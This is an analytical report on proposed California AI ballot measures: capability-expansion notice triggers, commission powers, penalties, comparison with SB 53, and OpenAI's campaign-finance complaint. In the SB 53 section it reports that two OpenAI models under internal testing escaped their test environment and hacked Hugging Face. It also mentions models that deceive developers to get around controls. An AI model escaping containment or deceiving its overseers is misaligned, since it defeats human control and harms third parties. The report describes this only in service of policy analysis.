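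Until the commission adopted its own definition, catastrophic harm had a fairly specific meaning. The AI system must have directly caused, or be about to cause, one of the following:

- at least ten deaths
- injuries that put at least 100 people in the hospital
- damage to critical infrastructure that would cut off essential services to more than 100,000 Californians for over 24 hours
- a compromise of the systems that count votes, register voters or certify elections

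AI operating outside human control also qualified if it posed an imminent risk of any of these.

The ban on delaying the whole industry applied to delay orders and did not mention emergency orders, so the commission could arguably have stopped every company's models for a few weeks if the same flaw made them all dangerous. Governor Newsom took up a related idea in September 2026. His executive order asked experts to consider a shutoff for AI systems but did not require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. Johnson (2026) reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that the experts' recommendations came out in November.

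### What would have triggered a notice at the start

The commission would have decided by regulation which changes counted as capability expansion. Until it did, companies would have used a list of seven triggers, and Oldham drafted some of them better than others.

The benchmark trigger would hardly have worked for the most advanced models. It applied when a system's performance improved by 20 percent or more on any of four tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of academic subjects), HumanEval (short programming problems), MATH (competition mathematics) and GSM8K (school arithmetic problems in words). Scores on these tests cannot exceed 100 percent. If the old score is *s*, a relative gain of 20 percent is possible only when

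1.2 × *s* ≤ 100, so *s* ≤ 83.3.

A model that scores 90 out of 100 would need 108 to set off the trigger. A 20 percent gain is possible only from a score of about 83 or lower, or 80 or lower if "20 percent" means 20 percentage points. Leading models had passed both limits on all four tests by the end of 2024, a year before Oldham filed. A company with a weaker model could still have set off the trigger by going from 70 to 84, so the rule would have applied to developers who were catching up but not to the leading ones.

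A regulator could make the trigger workable by counting errors instead of correct answers. Going from 90 to 92 cuts the errors from 10 percent to 8, a 20 percent reduction. But that is a strained reading of "performance improvements". The better remedy was in the text, which let the commission designate successor tests by notice once it was operating.

The computing trigger had a different flaw: it could cover a new system much smaller than one the company had already trained. It applied to training or deploying a system that used more than 10^26 operations, or 50 percent more than the company's previous best system, "whichever is lower". The 50 percent test therefore mattered only if the previous best system had used less than about 6.7 × 10^25 operations. A company that had already trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations would have had to give notice of a new one using 1.2 × 10^26, less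 than a quarter as much.

The other five triggers depended on how companies used their systems:

- a system gained more than five million new California users within six months
- a company first offered one for a sensitive use, such as medical diagnosis, legal advice, weapons or law enforcement
- a system could operate for more than 24 hours without a person checking in
- a system gained any ability to modify, copy or improve itself
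- a company removed or materially weakened existing safety measures

These would have caught important changes even without the benchmark trigger. They might also have produced a large number of notices, so the measure exempted changes that a company reasonably judged, in writing, not to increase the risk materially. The commission could audit those judgments and punish errors made in bad faith.

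### Commissioners, fees and penalties

The commission would have had seven members. The governor would have appointed three, subject to confirmation by the state Senate, the Attorney General two, and the Senate Rules Committee and the Speaker of the Assembly one each. Members could have served up to two six-year terms. They would have needed expertise in a relevant field, such as AI safety, economics or technology regulation, and a record of serious engagement with the effects of transformative AI.

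Oldham was clearly worried that the companies might capture their regulator. Commissioners could not work for a covered company while in office or for five years afterwards, and anyone who had held a senior job at one in the previous three years was ineligible. Before taking office, they had to promise in writing to put the long-term public interest above the companies' interests. Bias in favor of the companies was a ground for removal, but the text did not list bias against them as one.

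The companies would have paid for all this. Registration cost $250,000 for a company with less than $100 million in annual revenue from California, $1 million for one with up to $1 billion, and $5 million above that. Each company would then pay an annual assessment of up to 0.5 percent of its California revenue, with a minimum of $50,000 and a maximum of $20 million. The figures for a company that earns $2 billion a year in California are:

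| | Rule | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Fixed fee, credited against the first annual assessment | $5 million |
| Annual assessment | Up to 0.5% of California revenue | Up to $10 million |
| Expansion in breach of a delay or emergency order for 90 days | Up to 20% of California revenue during the violation | Up to $98.6 million |
| The same breach for a full year | As above | Up to $400 million |
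| Material breach of its protection plan for a full year | Up to 15% of California revenue during the violation | Up to $300 million |
| Failure to file a required report for 30 days | Up to $50,000 a day | Up to $1.5 million |

Because of the credit, the first year would cost the company at most $10 million in total. The Legislative Analyst's Office expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Three companies of this size would pay at most $30 million a year in assessments, so the commission's budget would have depended on there being several large companies to regulate. The state could also lend the commission up to $10 million to get started.

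Penalties near the maximum were large enough to outweigh most of the profit from releasing a model early. Executives, directors and owners of more than 5 percent could also personally owe up to $1 million per violation, plus their pay for the period, if they knowingly authorized or knowingly failed to prevent the violation. Lying to the commission about a system's capabilities or safety was a felony carrying two to six years in prison, as was willfully defying an emergency order if doing so created a substantial risk of catastrophic harm.

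California residents, employees of the companies and public-interest groups could have sued to stop a continuing violation after giving notice and allowing 30 days to fix it. They could have recovered legal fees if they won, but not damages, so private suits would have appealed more to advocacy groups than to people seeking compensation. Whistleblowers would have had a stronger financial motive, because they would have received 15 to 25 percent of the money collected if their original information led to penalties above $1 million. In the 90-day example, that would have been roughly $15 million to $25 million.

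### Was this a licensing system?

Ballotpedia's page on the initiative says the commission would have the power to "issue capability licenses" and to "process or deny capability expansion". Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* (2025) also describes a power to license AI companies. The amended text contains no such licenses. It uses the term "certification", and the commission's general powers are to "approve, condition, or delay" expansions.

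Both descriptions predate Oldham's amendments, which explains the difference. Oldham filed the initiative on December 1, 2025, and submitted his amendments on January 5, 2026. Ballotpedia's page cites the initiative as it stood on December 3, and the article appeared on December 11. The descriptions are therefore evidence of what the original text contained. They suggest that Oldham replaced licenses with certification and changed the power to deny expansions to a power to delay them.

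He also seems to have changed how the measure treats workers. Its original title was the California AI Worker Protection Act. In December, Wolffe's *Californians may be asked to weigh in on AI rules* described Oldham's two filings as requiring that workers share in the companies' benefits, and Ballotpedia listed benefits for displaced workers and the public among the aims of the protection plans. The amended text is based on compensation for harm. It describes companies' obligations as "not extraction of benefits" and prohibits any obligation that doesn't address a harm the company's AI has caused. The change would have made the measure easier to defend in court, because judges are more likely to accept a charge for damage than a demand for a share of profits.

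Most of Oldham's amended measure was closer to the American antitrust review of large mergers than to licensing. In a merger review, companies announce their plans, wait for a fixed period and then go ahead unless the government acts. A licensing system would have made AI companies wait for permission, but under most of the measure they could proceed once the notice period ended, and the commission had the burden of justifying any delay. A company that lost certification could stay in business, but it would have to give longer notice and could face delay orders.

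The definitions contain an exception that would have let the commission create a class of "High-Risk Expansion" and require companies to get its approval before proceeding. In effect, the commission would have been licensing those systems. The text did not list the systems that belonged in the class or set out separate grounds for refusing approval. The commission would have had to base its rules on written findings about risk, and companies could have challenged them in court.

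It is also unclear how this power would have fitted with the rest of the measure. Certified companies could expand after 14 days unless the commission issued an emergency order, so a certified company would surely have argued that it never needed approval. An uncertified company could have argued that silence counted as consent after 45 days, even for high-risk systems. A court might have accepted either argument, and the commission would have had to defeat both to have a strong licensing power.

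The proposal is best described as a system of notice and limited delay, under which the commission could also choose to require licenses for the most dangerous systems. In the official summary, the California Attorney General told voters that companies must notify the commission before an expansion, and that the commission could limit expansion if a company's safety plan was inadequate. The summary doesn't mention the licensing option. It also makes the ordinary delay power look broader than it was, because it leaves out the comparison with a certified rival. Oldham's public benefit measure went further, since the Attorney General of California's *Regulates Certain Public Benefit Corporations and Nonprofits* (2026) lists commission approval among the measure's general requirements.

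### How it compares with SB 53

California already had a law on frontier AI, SB 53, when Oldham amended his measure. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, called SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, the first state law designed to address potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Oldham's measure would not have repealed SB 53, so large developers would have had to comply with both.

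SB 53 works mainly through disclosure. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. They must publish a report on each new model by the time they release it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The main differences from Oldham's measure are these:

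| | SB 53 | AI Safety Commission measure |
|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | Catastrophic risks: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | Five categories, including job losses and concentration of power |
| Safety standard | The company's own published framework | Best practices that at least one covered company has carried out |
| Before a new model | Publish a report by release | Give 14 or 45 days' notice; possible delay |
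| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No fixed deadline for reporting |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | Up to 20% of California revenue during a violation |
| Who can enforce it | Attorney General | Commission, and private parties seeking court orders |

The most important difference is who sets the standard. Under SB 53, each company decides how much risk to accept and what to do about it. The state can punish a company for breaking its own rules or misleading the public about them, but it can't reject a framework for being too weak. Oldham's measure would have compared each company with its competitors, making it harder for a company to hide low standards. The commission would also have had to make the difficult judgment of whether one company's safeguards were better than another's, often within a month and a half.

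SB 53 would also have been easier to correct than Oldham's measure. The legislature can amend SB 53 with an ordinary bill, while changing the measure would have taken a two-thirds vote in both houses, and any amendment that weakened it would also have needed voters' approval. This could have been a problem because the measure named four outdated benchmarks, although the commission could have updated many technical rules by regulation.

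In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident, though the company disclosed it anyway, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Most of the law's reporting rules apply only to incidents involving death, injury or a catastrophe. Another covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents.

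Oldham's measure would have applied to such models earlier. Its temporary rules required a company to give notice before training a system with more than 10^26 operations, and the harms it covered included cybersecurity breaches and AI that evades human control. The commission could also have issued an emergency order if a model was actively getting around required safety controls, but it would first have had to know about the problem. The measure set no fixed duty to report incidents, so the commission would have relied on audits, whistleblowers and whatever reporting it had required of the company. An order issued after the hack would have been too late to protect Hugging Face.

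The commission would also have certified independent evaluators to help it assess and audit companies. California has since adopted something similar. In September 2026 Newsom signed a law that sets up certification for independent organizations to review AI models for safety risks, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Those organizations recommend ways to address the risks they find, whereas Oldham's evaluators would have worked under a commission that could delay a model.

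## The proposed commission for public benefit AI companies, and a rival measure filed the same day

Oldham's other initiative, the public benefit measure (25-0033), covered fewer companies than the AI Safety Commission measure but gave the state much more power over them. He filed both on December 1, 2025. On the same day, Poornima Ramarao, the mother of OpenAI whistleblower Suchir Balaji, filed the nonprofit conversion measure (25-0032) with CANI's backing. Her measure and Oldham's public benefit measure shared some unusual ideas, which raises the question of whether the same people were involved in both.

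This account of the public benefit measure relies on two official descriptions rather than Oldham's own wording. The California Legislative Analyst's Office, the state's fiscal adviser, reviewed the measure in *A.G. File No. 2025-033* (2026), and the California Attorney General wrote a short summary for petitions, *Initiative 25-0033* (2026). The two descriptions differ on which companies the measure covered.

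### Which companies the public benefit measure covered

The Legislative Analyst's Office listed three conditions: spending on computing above a threshold, a connection to California, and status as a public benefit corporation or nonprofit. It gave no figures for the first two but described the companies as a "narrow category".

OpenAI was the obvious candidate for regulation under the measure. Anthropic, a competitor that makes the Claude models, was another because it is also a public benefit corporation. Google and Meta are ordinary corporations, so the measure would not have covered them even if their models were just as dangerous. Oldham's approach has some logic, since it is fair to ask a company that has promised to serve the public to keep its promise. But it would also have favored companies that made no such promise, and given founders of AI companies a strong reason to choose an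 ordinary corporate form.

In the petition summary, the Attorney General describes the regulated companies as public benefit corporations or nonprofits incorporated "under California law". OpenAI's business is a Delaware public benefit corporation (NYU Law, 2026). Its nonprofit parent and Anthropic are also Delaware corporations. Under a literal reading of the summary, the measure would have covered none of them.

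Oldham almost certainly did not intend that, and the looser condition in the Legislative Analyst's review fits the proposal better. But if the phrase came from his text, OpenAI would have had a good argument that the law did not apply to it.

### Plans, public competitions and permission to expand

Each covered company would have had to write a public benefit plan and get it approved by a new, independent seven-member commission within the state Department of Justice. The plan had to explain how the company would fulfill its stated commitment to the public or to humanity, keep its AI systems safe and under human oversight, and address concerns about governance and the concentration of power. The California Attorney General also lists helping workers displaced by AI among the companies' duties. OpenAI would have had to turn its mission of benefiting all of humanity into specific commitments,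 which the commission could have rejected as inadequate.

The commission would also have held an annual competition for the public to propose better ways to meet these goals, and it would have compared the companies' plans with one another. If a university team had entered a method for detecting when a model evades human oversight that was better than anything in OpenAI's plan, the commission could presumably have considered it when it next set standards for the plans.

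The competition would have avoided the main weakness of the AI Safety Commission measure, whose standard could never exceed the best safeguards already in use at some company. But that limit also protected against infeasible requirements, since at least one company would already be meeting them. The competition lacked this protection, because entrants wouldn't have to run the company afterwards and the Legislative Analyst's Office described no rule that a winning idea had to be feasible.

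If the measure covered only OpenAI and Anthropic, the commission would have had to compare the plans of two rivals whose governance differs in ways that are hard to rank. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, Anthropic's trustees, who help choose its directors, have no financial stake in the company, whereas OpenAI's foundation is a large shareholder in the business it controls. OpenAI's foundation therefore has far more money for charity but also more reason to want the company to grow quickly, and the commission would have had to decide how much that mattered.

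The commission could also have overseen some of the companies' governance practices and their "material financial transactions", which might well have included a large funding round. It could have audited and investigated companies, given them binding directives and issued emergency orders.

Under the public benefit measure, a company would have needed the commission's approval before substantially expanding an AI system's capabilities. The AI Safety Commission measure would generally have let a company go ahead if the regulator did nothing before the notice period ended. Neither official description of the public benefit measure mentions a similar default. If it had none, the commission could have held up a model just by not deciding.

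The Department of Justice would have exercised all these powers until the commission was ready. The Attorney General runs that department, so the office that had negotiated OpenAI's restructuring would have temporarily regulated the company's new models.

### How much harsher the penalties were

Consider a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, $2 billion of it from California. It expands an AI system's capabilities in defiance of the regulator and keeps the system running for a year. The maximum civil penalties would have been:

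- AI Safety Commission measure: 20% × $2 billion = **$400 million**
- Public benefit measure, at the opening rate: 5% × $10 billion = **$500 million**
- Public benefit measure, at the highest rate: 100% × $10 billion = **$10 billion**

The highest penalty rate, for violations that a company left uncorrected for periods set in the measure, would have been 25 times the maximum under Oldham's other measure.

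The calculation assumes that the penalties applied to worldwide revenue. The California Legislative Analyst's Office implied this by describing the penalties as a share of "annual gross revenue" but the annual assessments as a share of California gross revenue. If the penalties, like the assessments, applied only to California revenue, they would have started at $100 million and risen to $2 billion, still five times the other measure's maximum. In either case, the company would surely have challenged a fine equal to a full year's revenue as unconstitutionally excessive.

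The annual assessment was also higher, at 1 to 2 percent of California revenue, or $20 million to $40 million for this company, compared with at most $10 million under the AI Safety Commission measure. Executives who knowingly broke the law or allowed others to do so faced penalties of up to $10 million per violation, ten times the maximum in the other measure.

Felonies carried up to five years in prison under the public benefit measure and up to six under the AI Safety Commission measure. But under the public benefit measure, executives could commit a felony just by willfully expanding a system without authorization, while under the other measure they also had to defy an emergency order and create a substantial risk of catastrophe. The felony fine could reach $10 million or twice the financial gain from the misconduct. Private individuals could also sue for damages under the public benefit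 measure, but not under the AI Safety Commission measure.

This difference probably arose partly because Oldham apparently softened the AI Safety Commission measure when he amended it in January. He never amended the public benefit measure, so state officials reviewed the text he filed on December 1. That text may show what he originally intended for both measures.

### Ramarao's measure as first filed

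The nonprofit conversion measure was based on charity law. According to Ballotpedia's *California Oversight of Nonprofit Scientific and Technological Research Organizations Initiative (2026)*, the original version covered current and former nonprofits that had more than $1 billion in assets, had a stated mission of research for the benefit of humanity or the public good, and did scientific or technological research themselves or through organizations they controlled. OpenAI met all of these conditions, though the text didn't name it.

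An oversight board of seven to nine members within the Department of Justice would have supervised these organizations. It would have included a Nobel laureate, two tenured professors and up to two former employees of a regulated organization. Three seats would have gone to people who had written proposals on how the organizations could best fulfill their charitable missions, or to representatives of those people.

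The board would have been able to reverse an organization's conversion from nonprofit to for-profit, including any since January 1, 2024. OpenAI had completed its restructuring five weeks before Ramarao filed. A second rule, called charitable encumbrance, would have tied assets to the purpose a charity first intended for them. If OpenAI developed a technology as a charity and then transferred it to a business, the business would have had to use it in line with the original mission.

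The campaign was open about targeting OpenAI. Wolffe reported in December that the initiative aimed to reverse the company's conversion. The campaign also openly asked for money from people who had their own reasons to oppose OpenAI. Ballotpedia found an open letter on its website addressed to Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The letter is weak evidence either way about who was paying, because a group secretly backed by Musk might have avoided such a public appeal to him or might have made one as cover.

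### The version that went to voters for signatures

On January 5, the same day Oldham amended his measure, Ramarao replaced her original text with *California Charitable Fraud Prevention Act* (Ramarao, 2026), which is about fifty pages long. The new version omits the board's power to reverse conversions and the date of January 1, 2024. A court could still undo transactions "in violation of this chapter", but OpenAI completed its restructuring more than a year before the law could have taken effect, so the restructuring could hardly have violated it. CalMatters (2026) still described a power to revoke conversions later that month, probably from the December text.

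Ramarao's amended measure would instead have supervised OpenAI closely in its new form. It would have made a converting charity's promises to California's attorney general legally enforceable. OpenAI's promises were in the memorandum of October 2025, and each breach could have cost the company up to $5 million. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions by OpenAI across that memorandum and a separate statement from Delaware's attorney general, but Ramarao's definition would not have covered promises made only to Delaware.

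The rules on directors would have had the most immediate effect. At least three-quarters of the OpenAI Foundation's directors would have had to be independent, and anyone who had served on the company's board in the past three years would not have counted. Nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the foundation would have had to replace most of its directors. Ramarao's lawyers appear to have written an exception allowing one person to serve on both boards, but it applies only to independent directors, and the definition excludes anyone on the company's board.

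A seven-member board, now described as a separate state agency, would have decided what a company's public commitments required in practice. Anyone could send it proposals. The board had to choose the best one or combine several, and prefer the company's own when the leading proposals were about equally good. It could not impose an infeasible standard, but lower profits did not make a standard infeasible. The commitments included written public statements by the company's predecessors and claims made when asking for donations, so the board could have relied on what OpenAI wrote as a small research charity.

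Under the amended measure, OpenAI would also have needed the board's approval before materially expanding its technology's capabilities, and the board would normally have had 90 days to decide. Until the board adopted its first regulations, OpenAI would have had to give 90 days' notice instead. The timetable allowed 300 days to appoint the board and another year for the regulations, so the notice requirement could have applied for about 22 months.

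Most of the fines were modest for a company of OpenAI's size. Expanding without approval carried a fine of up to $10 million per violation plus any commercial benefit gained, and evading the law carried a fine of up to $20 million. Willful violations were misdemeanors punishable by up to a year in jail.

The exception was a "recapture fee", which the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-032* (2026) treats as a penalty. The fee would have been at least the market value of the charity's assets, which in OpenAI's case included the foundation's $130 billion stake. A company could owe it if it lost the board's certification for a year or gave up the foundation's control without a court's approval. It is uncertain whether OpenAI would ever have owed the fee, because the measure required companies to agree to it as a condition of converting, and OpenAI had signed its memorandum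 ten weeks earlier.

Ramarao also widened the measure beyond OpenAI by dropping the $1 billion threshold. It now covered any research charity that transferred "substantial assets" to a business, but it did not define "substantial". A medical institute that moved its drug patents into a company might have had to be certified every year and answer to the board, although only developers of transformative technology needed approval to expand their capabilities.

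### Did the same people write both?

OpenAI would allege in February that the two campaigns were coordinated. The main terms of the measures compare as follows:

| | Oldham's public benefit measure | Ramarao's measure, December 1 | Ramarao's measure, January 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covered | Large AI companies that are public benefit corporations or nonprofits | Current or former research nonprofits with over $1 billion in assets | Research charities that convert or transfer substantial assets, and the businesses that receive them |
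| Role for the public | Annual competition for better plans | Authors of proposals get three board seats | Anyone may propose standards at any time |
| Past conversions | No power to reverse them in the official descriptions | Board could reverse those since 2024 | New duties for organizations that have already converted |
| More capable AI | Commission approval | No rule in Ballotpedia's description | Board approval |
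| Highest civil penalty | 100% of annual gross revenue | None in Ballotpedia's description | $20 million per violation, or the recapture fee |

The most suggestive similarity between the two measures is the role they give the public. Many of OpenAI's critics wanted more oversight and worried about concentrated power, so two of them could easily have written those concerns into separate measures independently. It is much less common to ask the public for ideas on how an AI company should keep its promises and then build the answers into regulation. CalMatters described both initiatives as creating a commission to host competitions for such ideas.

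Copying is unlikely, because neither Oldham nor Ramarao could have taken the idea from the other's published filing. Oldham never amended the public benefit measure, so his competition was in the December 1 text, and Ramarao's text of the same day included the board seats for proposal authors. They might have had a common drafter, seen each other's drafts or borrowed from the same earlier proposal, or the similarity might be a coincidence.

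The shared phrase "capability expansion" is weaker evidence. Ballotpedia used it in December to describe Oldham's AI Safety Commission measure, and it appears throughout Ramarao's amended text. Her list of changes that need approval also resembles Oldham's, and both include more computing power, wider deployment, greater autonomy and "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that improves itself. But Oldham's December text was public for weeks before Ramarao amended hers, so her lawyers could have read it. Many people who work on AI safety would also have written a similar list.

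The letters that accompanied the January amendments are weaker evidence than they look. They share a date, a method of delivery and several nearly identical sentences. But January 5 was the last day to amend any initiative filed on December 1, because proponents can make amendments until five days after the 30-day public review ends. The declaration that the changes are "reasonably germane" to the original measure comes from the Elections Code, and proponents commonly reuse one another's letters. Unlike Ramarao, who directed inquiries to lawyers at Rutan & Tucker, Oldham directed them to himself and named no lawyer.

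The measures differ more in substance. Ramarao relied on the law of charitable trusts, which requires assets given for a purpose to keep serving it. Anthropic was never a charity, so her measure would not have applied to it, but Oldham's probably would have. Ramarao also set nearly all her penalties in dollars, while Oldham set his main civil penalties as a share of revenue. If one person wrote both measures, that person started from a different legal theory and chose different targets for each.

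The two measures could still have had a common sponsor. Campaigns in California sometimes file several versions of an idea and decide later which to pursue, and a sponsor might have wanted one measure based on charity law and another based on regulation. Filing them under different names would have been less common, and could have concealed the connection.

The texts therefore give some reason to suspect contact between the people behind them, mainly because of the competitions. They don't identify a common author or show that anyone paid Oldham. Even proof of a common author would not have established a violation of the Political Reform Act, which lets one person draft measures for two proponents, so OpenAI needed evidence about money.

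## What OpenAI's complaint of February 2026 alleged, and how strong the case was

OpenAI complained to the FPPC again in the last week of February 2026, apparently on February 23. Brian Hauck signed the complaint for the company. OpenAI asked the agency to investigate Oldham's ties to people in the technology industry and renewed its accusations against CANI. The New York Post reported on the complaint that week, according to SFist.

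OpenAI's complaint of February 2026 mainly concerned campaign reporting. OpenAI alleged that CANI had failed to report likely contributions. Because OpenAI complained to a regulator rather than suing, it could not win damages and Oldham did not have to appear in court. The complaint was separate from OpenAI's complaint of July 2025, which Newsmax described as an accusation about state lobbying law.

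OpenAI's case against Oldham rested on his connections. OpenAI argued that he had aimed his measures at its corporate structure and was coordinating with CANI. It pointed out that his stepsister worked for Anthropic, a competitor, and that his mother knew Guy Ravine, an entrepreneur who had lost a trademark case to OpenAI. Oldham, Ravine and Anthropic denied that Ravine or Anthropic had anything to do with the measures.

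Once the proposals were public, people who work on AI policy also kept asking Oldham why someone with no campaign experience had filed them, and many advocates dismissed the proposals. He told Politico that he had never planned a serious campaign and only wanted people to see his ideas. He called himself a "nobody" who had worked for years at his family's small boat-charter business and had once hoped to make films.

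### Were the measures aimed at OpenAI?

The simplest way to test this allegation is to apply each measure's definition to the leading AI companies of February 2026.

The AI Safety Commission measure applied only to large companies that did substantial research in California and had a sufficiently capable AI system. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, Meta has its headquarters in Menlo Park, and xAI had its main office in Palo Alto. Google's case is slightly less clear because its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London. But a company could also meet the research requirement by having 100 people in California working mainly on frontier AI, and Google has far more than that.

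All five companies easily met the size test. Each spent more than $500 million a year on AI research and development, for example, and was worth more than $10 billion. Their best models could also pass professional examinations in at least three of the five fields on Oldham's list, which was enough under the temporary rules.

Meta might have tried to use the exemption for models with openly released weights, but Oldham limited it to licenses that permit "unrestricted use, modification, and redistribution". The license for Meta's Llama models requires the largest technology companies to ask Meta for permission, so it probably would not have qualified.

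The public benefit measure covered only public benefit corporations and nonprofits, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office. That would include OpenAI and Anthropic, assuming they spent enough on computing, but not Google or Meta, which are ordinary companies. xAI began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada but had given up that status by May 2024, and Elon Musk's SpaceX bought it in February 2026.

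| Company | Legal form | State of incorporation | AI Safety Commission measure | Public benefit measure, as the Legislative Analyst described it | Public benefit measure, if limited to companies formed "under California law" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit | Delaware | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | Delaware | Covered | Probably covered | Not covered |
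| Google | Ordinary company owned by Alphabet | Delaware | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Delaware | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| xAI | Ordinary company owned by SpaceX | Nevada | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The last column is based on a literal reading of the California Attorney General's petition summary, under which the measure would have covered none of the companies in the table. Oldham can't have wanted that, so the fifth column is a better guide to his intentions.

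OpenAI was therefore wrong about the AI Safety Commission measure, which treated OpenAI like its competitors. The California Attorney General does not mention corporate form among that measure's main points. OpenAI had a much better argument about the public benefit measure. The company was one of two obvious targets, and the measure's central idea, holding a company to its promises to humanity, closely fits the debate over OpenAI's restructuring. A month before the complaint, CalMatters had also interpreted two of the AI proposals as aimed at conversions like OpenAI's.

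Even so, the public benefit measure would have applied the same rules to Anthropic as to OpenAI, and it would have given Google, Meta and xAI an advantage over both.

The Political Reform Act also allows initiatives aimed at one company. The state constitution is stricter, barring initiatives that name or identify a private corporation to perform a function or to have any power or duty. This is one reason drafters define a category of companies instead of naming one, even when the intended company is obvious. OpenAI could have argued in court that the public benefit measure identified it by description, but this would have been difficult because Anthropic was in the same category. The FPPC does not decide such questions. Before the FPPC, the targeting allegation could at most help explain why someone might have wanted to pay for the measures.

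### The stepsister at Anthropic

Nobody disputes that Oldham's stepsister is a senior employee of Anthropic. Oldham said they had not been close since his stepfather died 20 years earlier and that her job was "just a pure coincidence." Anthropic said it had no connection with the measures and opposed them. It also objected to "what appears to be a personal attack on one of our employees."

A denial from Anthropic is weak evidence, since a company that had secretly backed the measures would probably have denied it too. It is more useful to ask what Anthropic could have gained from backing them.

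The best argument that Anthropic had a motive comes from the AI Safety Commission measure. Certified companies had a notice period 31 days shorter than uncertified ones and were exempt from ordinary delay orders. Anthropic presents itself as unusually committed to safety. If it expected to be certified and OpenAI not to be, it might have looked forward to a head start of at least 31 days on every major release. The commission could also have used Anthropic's own safeguards as the standard for delaying OpenAI.

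But Anthropic could not have been sure of getting that advantage. Certification required the best practices in all five categories of harm, including compensation for displaced workers and limits on the concentration of power, where Anthropic had no obvious lead. The company would also have owed annual assessments, and its executives could have been personally liable.

The public benefit measure is even harder to explain as Anthropic's work. It would have exposed Anthropic to higher assessments and much harsher penalties without affecting Google. If Anthropic had wanted to use the ballot against OpenAI, it could have excluded itself by writing a measure about former charities, like Ramarao's, which was filed the same day.

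This argument about the company's interests doesn't rule out an employee acting on their own. Someone at Anthropic might sincerely have wanted strict regulation of the whole industry, including their employer. But OpenAI needed evidence that the stepsister had done something, and her job and her relation to Oldham show only that she could have known about the measures.

Oldham's own text would have barred people from the AI Safety Commission if an immediate family member was a top executive, director or large shareholder of a covered company, or had practical authority over its AI systems. A stepsister in some other senior job might well have fallen outside the rule. Oldham said he "didn't even think of her", but someone who had considered family conflicts of interest when drafting the rule could have expected questions about his own family.

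### Did Oldham write the measures himself?

Oldham said that he had no help from lawyers, consultants or other professionals and used chatbots for the legal details. At first sight, the AI Safety Commission measure makes this hard to believe. The amended text runs to 28 pages and requires a company's obligations to have an "essential nexus" to the harm it has caused and to be "roughly proportional" to that harm. Few people who run boat charters would know these phrases, which come from US Supreme Court cases about the conditions that governments may attach to building permits.

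By late 2025, though, chatbots could produce long and fairly competent legal drafts, so technical language was no longer good evidence that a lawyer had been involved. The mistakes in the text are more informative.

One of them is in the definition of catastrophic harm, which relies on critical infrastructure "as defined by California Government Code Section 8571". That section lets the governor suspend certain state laws during an emergency and does not define critical infrastructure. Chatbots often produce citations like this, which look right but point to the wrong provision. A law firm that specializes in initiatives would probably have checked it, especially because the definition determined when the commission could issue emergency orders.

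The choice of benchmarks is another clue. In January 2026 Oldham's text still measured progress with four tests that had become too easy for the leading models. Anyone working on advanced models at Anthropic would have known this, but a chatbot whose training data was a year or two old might have suggested those four tests.

There are smaller signs of hasty or inexperienced editing. The cover letter of January 5 still uses the measure's old title. Two overlapping subsections cover what happens when the commission misses a deadline. The text lets the commission require prior approval for high-risk systems but does not reconcile this with the rule that silence counts as consent.

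These details support Oldham's account that professionals did not write the measure. They are weaker evidence that he worked alone, because a friend using a chatbot could have made the same mistakes. They also concern only the AI Safety Commission measure, while authorship matters most for the public benefit measure, which resembles Ramarao's.

### Guy Ravine and the trademark case

Ravine had a clearer reason than Anthropic to dislike OpenAI. He owned the web address open.ai and applied to register "Open AI" as a trademark in December 2015, just as OpenAI was announcing its launch. He maintains that he had the idea first. OpenAI sued him and his company, Open Artificial Intelligence, in federal court in 2023. In 2024 the court barred him from using the name, and an appeals court upheld that order. OpenAI won the case in 2025.

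SFist reported that Oldham's mother is a friend of Ravine's and once invested in him. Oldham said he had met Ravine a few times about ten years earlier. Ravine denied any part in the measures.

This connection is more striking than the one to Anthropic. Large AI companies employ thousands of people in the Bay Area, where Oldham grew up, so it isn't remarkable for someone from there to have a relative at one of them. Very few people have fought OpenAI in court for years over its name. If investigators could interview only one of the people OpenAI connected to Oldham, Ravine would have been a sensible choice.

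But the connection is through a third person and, according to Oldham, is a decade old. The only money anyone has described went from Oldham's mother to Ravine. To establish a campaign finance violation, OpenAI needed to show that Ravine provided money or paid services to Oldham or his campaign.

OpenAI also had many chances to find a link. It looked into Oldham's background after he filed, and he could have been connected to any of its opponents, including Musk, Meta, Anthropic, former employees, charities and people it had sued. The connection could also run through relatives and their friends and investments. A search that wide will often find something, so the link to Ravine is much weaker evidence than it would be if OpenAI had predicted it before looking.

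The friendship with Ravine and the stepsister's job also don't strengthen each other much as evidence. If either Ravine or Anthropic was behind the measures alone, the link to the other was a coincidence. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the two were cooperating.

### What the law means by coordination

OpenAI's allegation that Oldham coordinated with CANI is less serious than it sounds, because two ballot measure campaigns in California may share plans, advisers and even a drafter. They generally have no contribution limits to evade by working together. But coordination changes what they must report, because a payment that one campaign makes in cooperation with another, or at its request, may count as a contribution to the other campaign.

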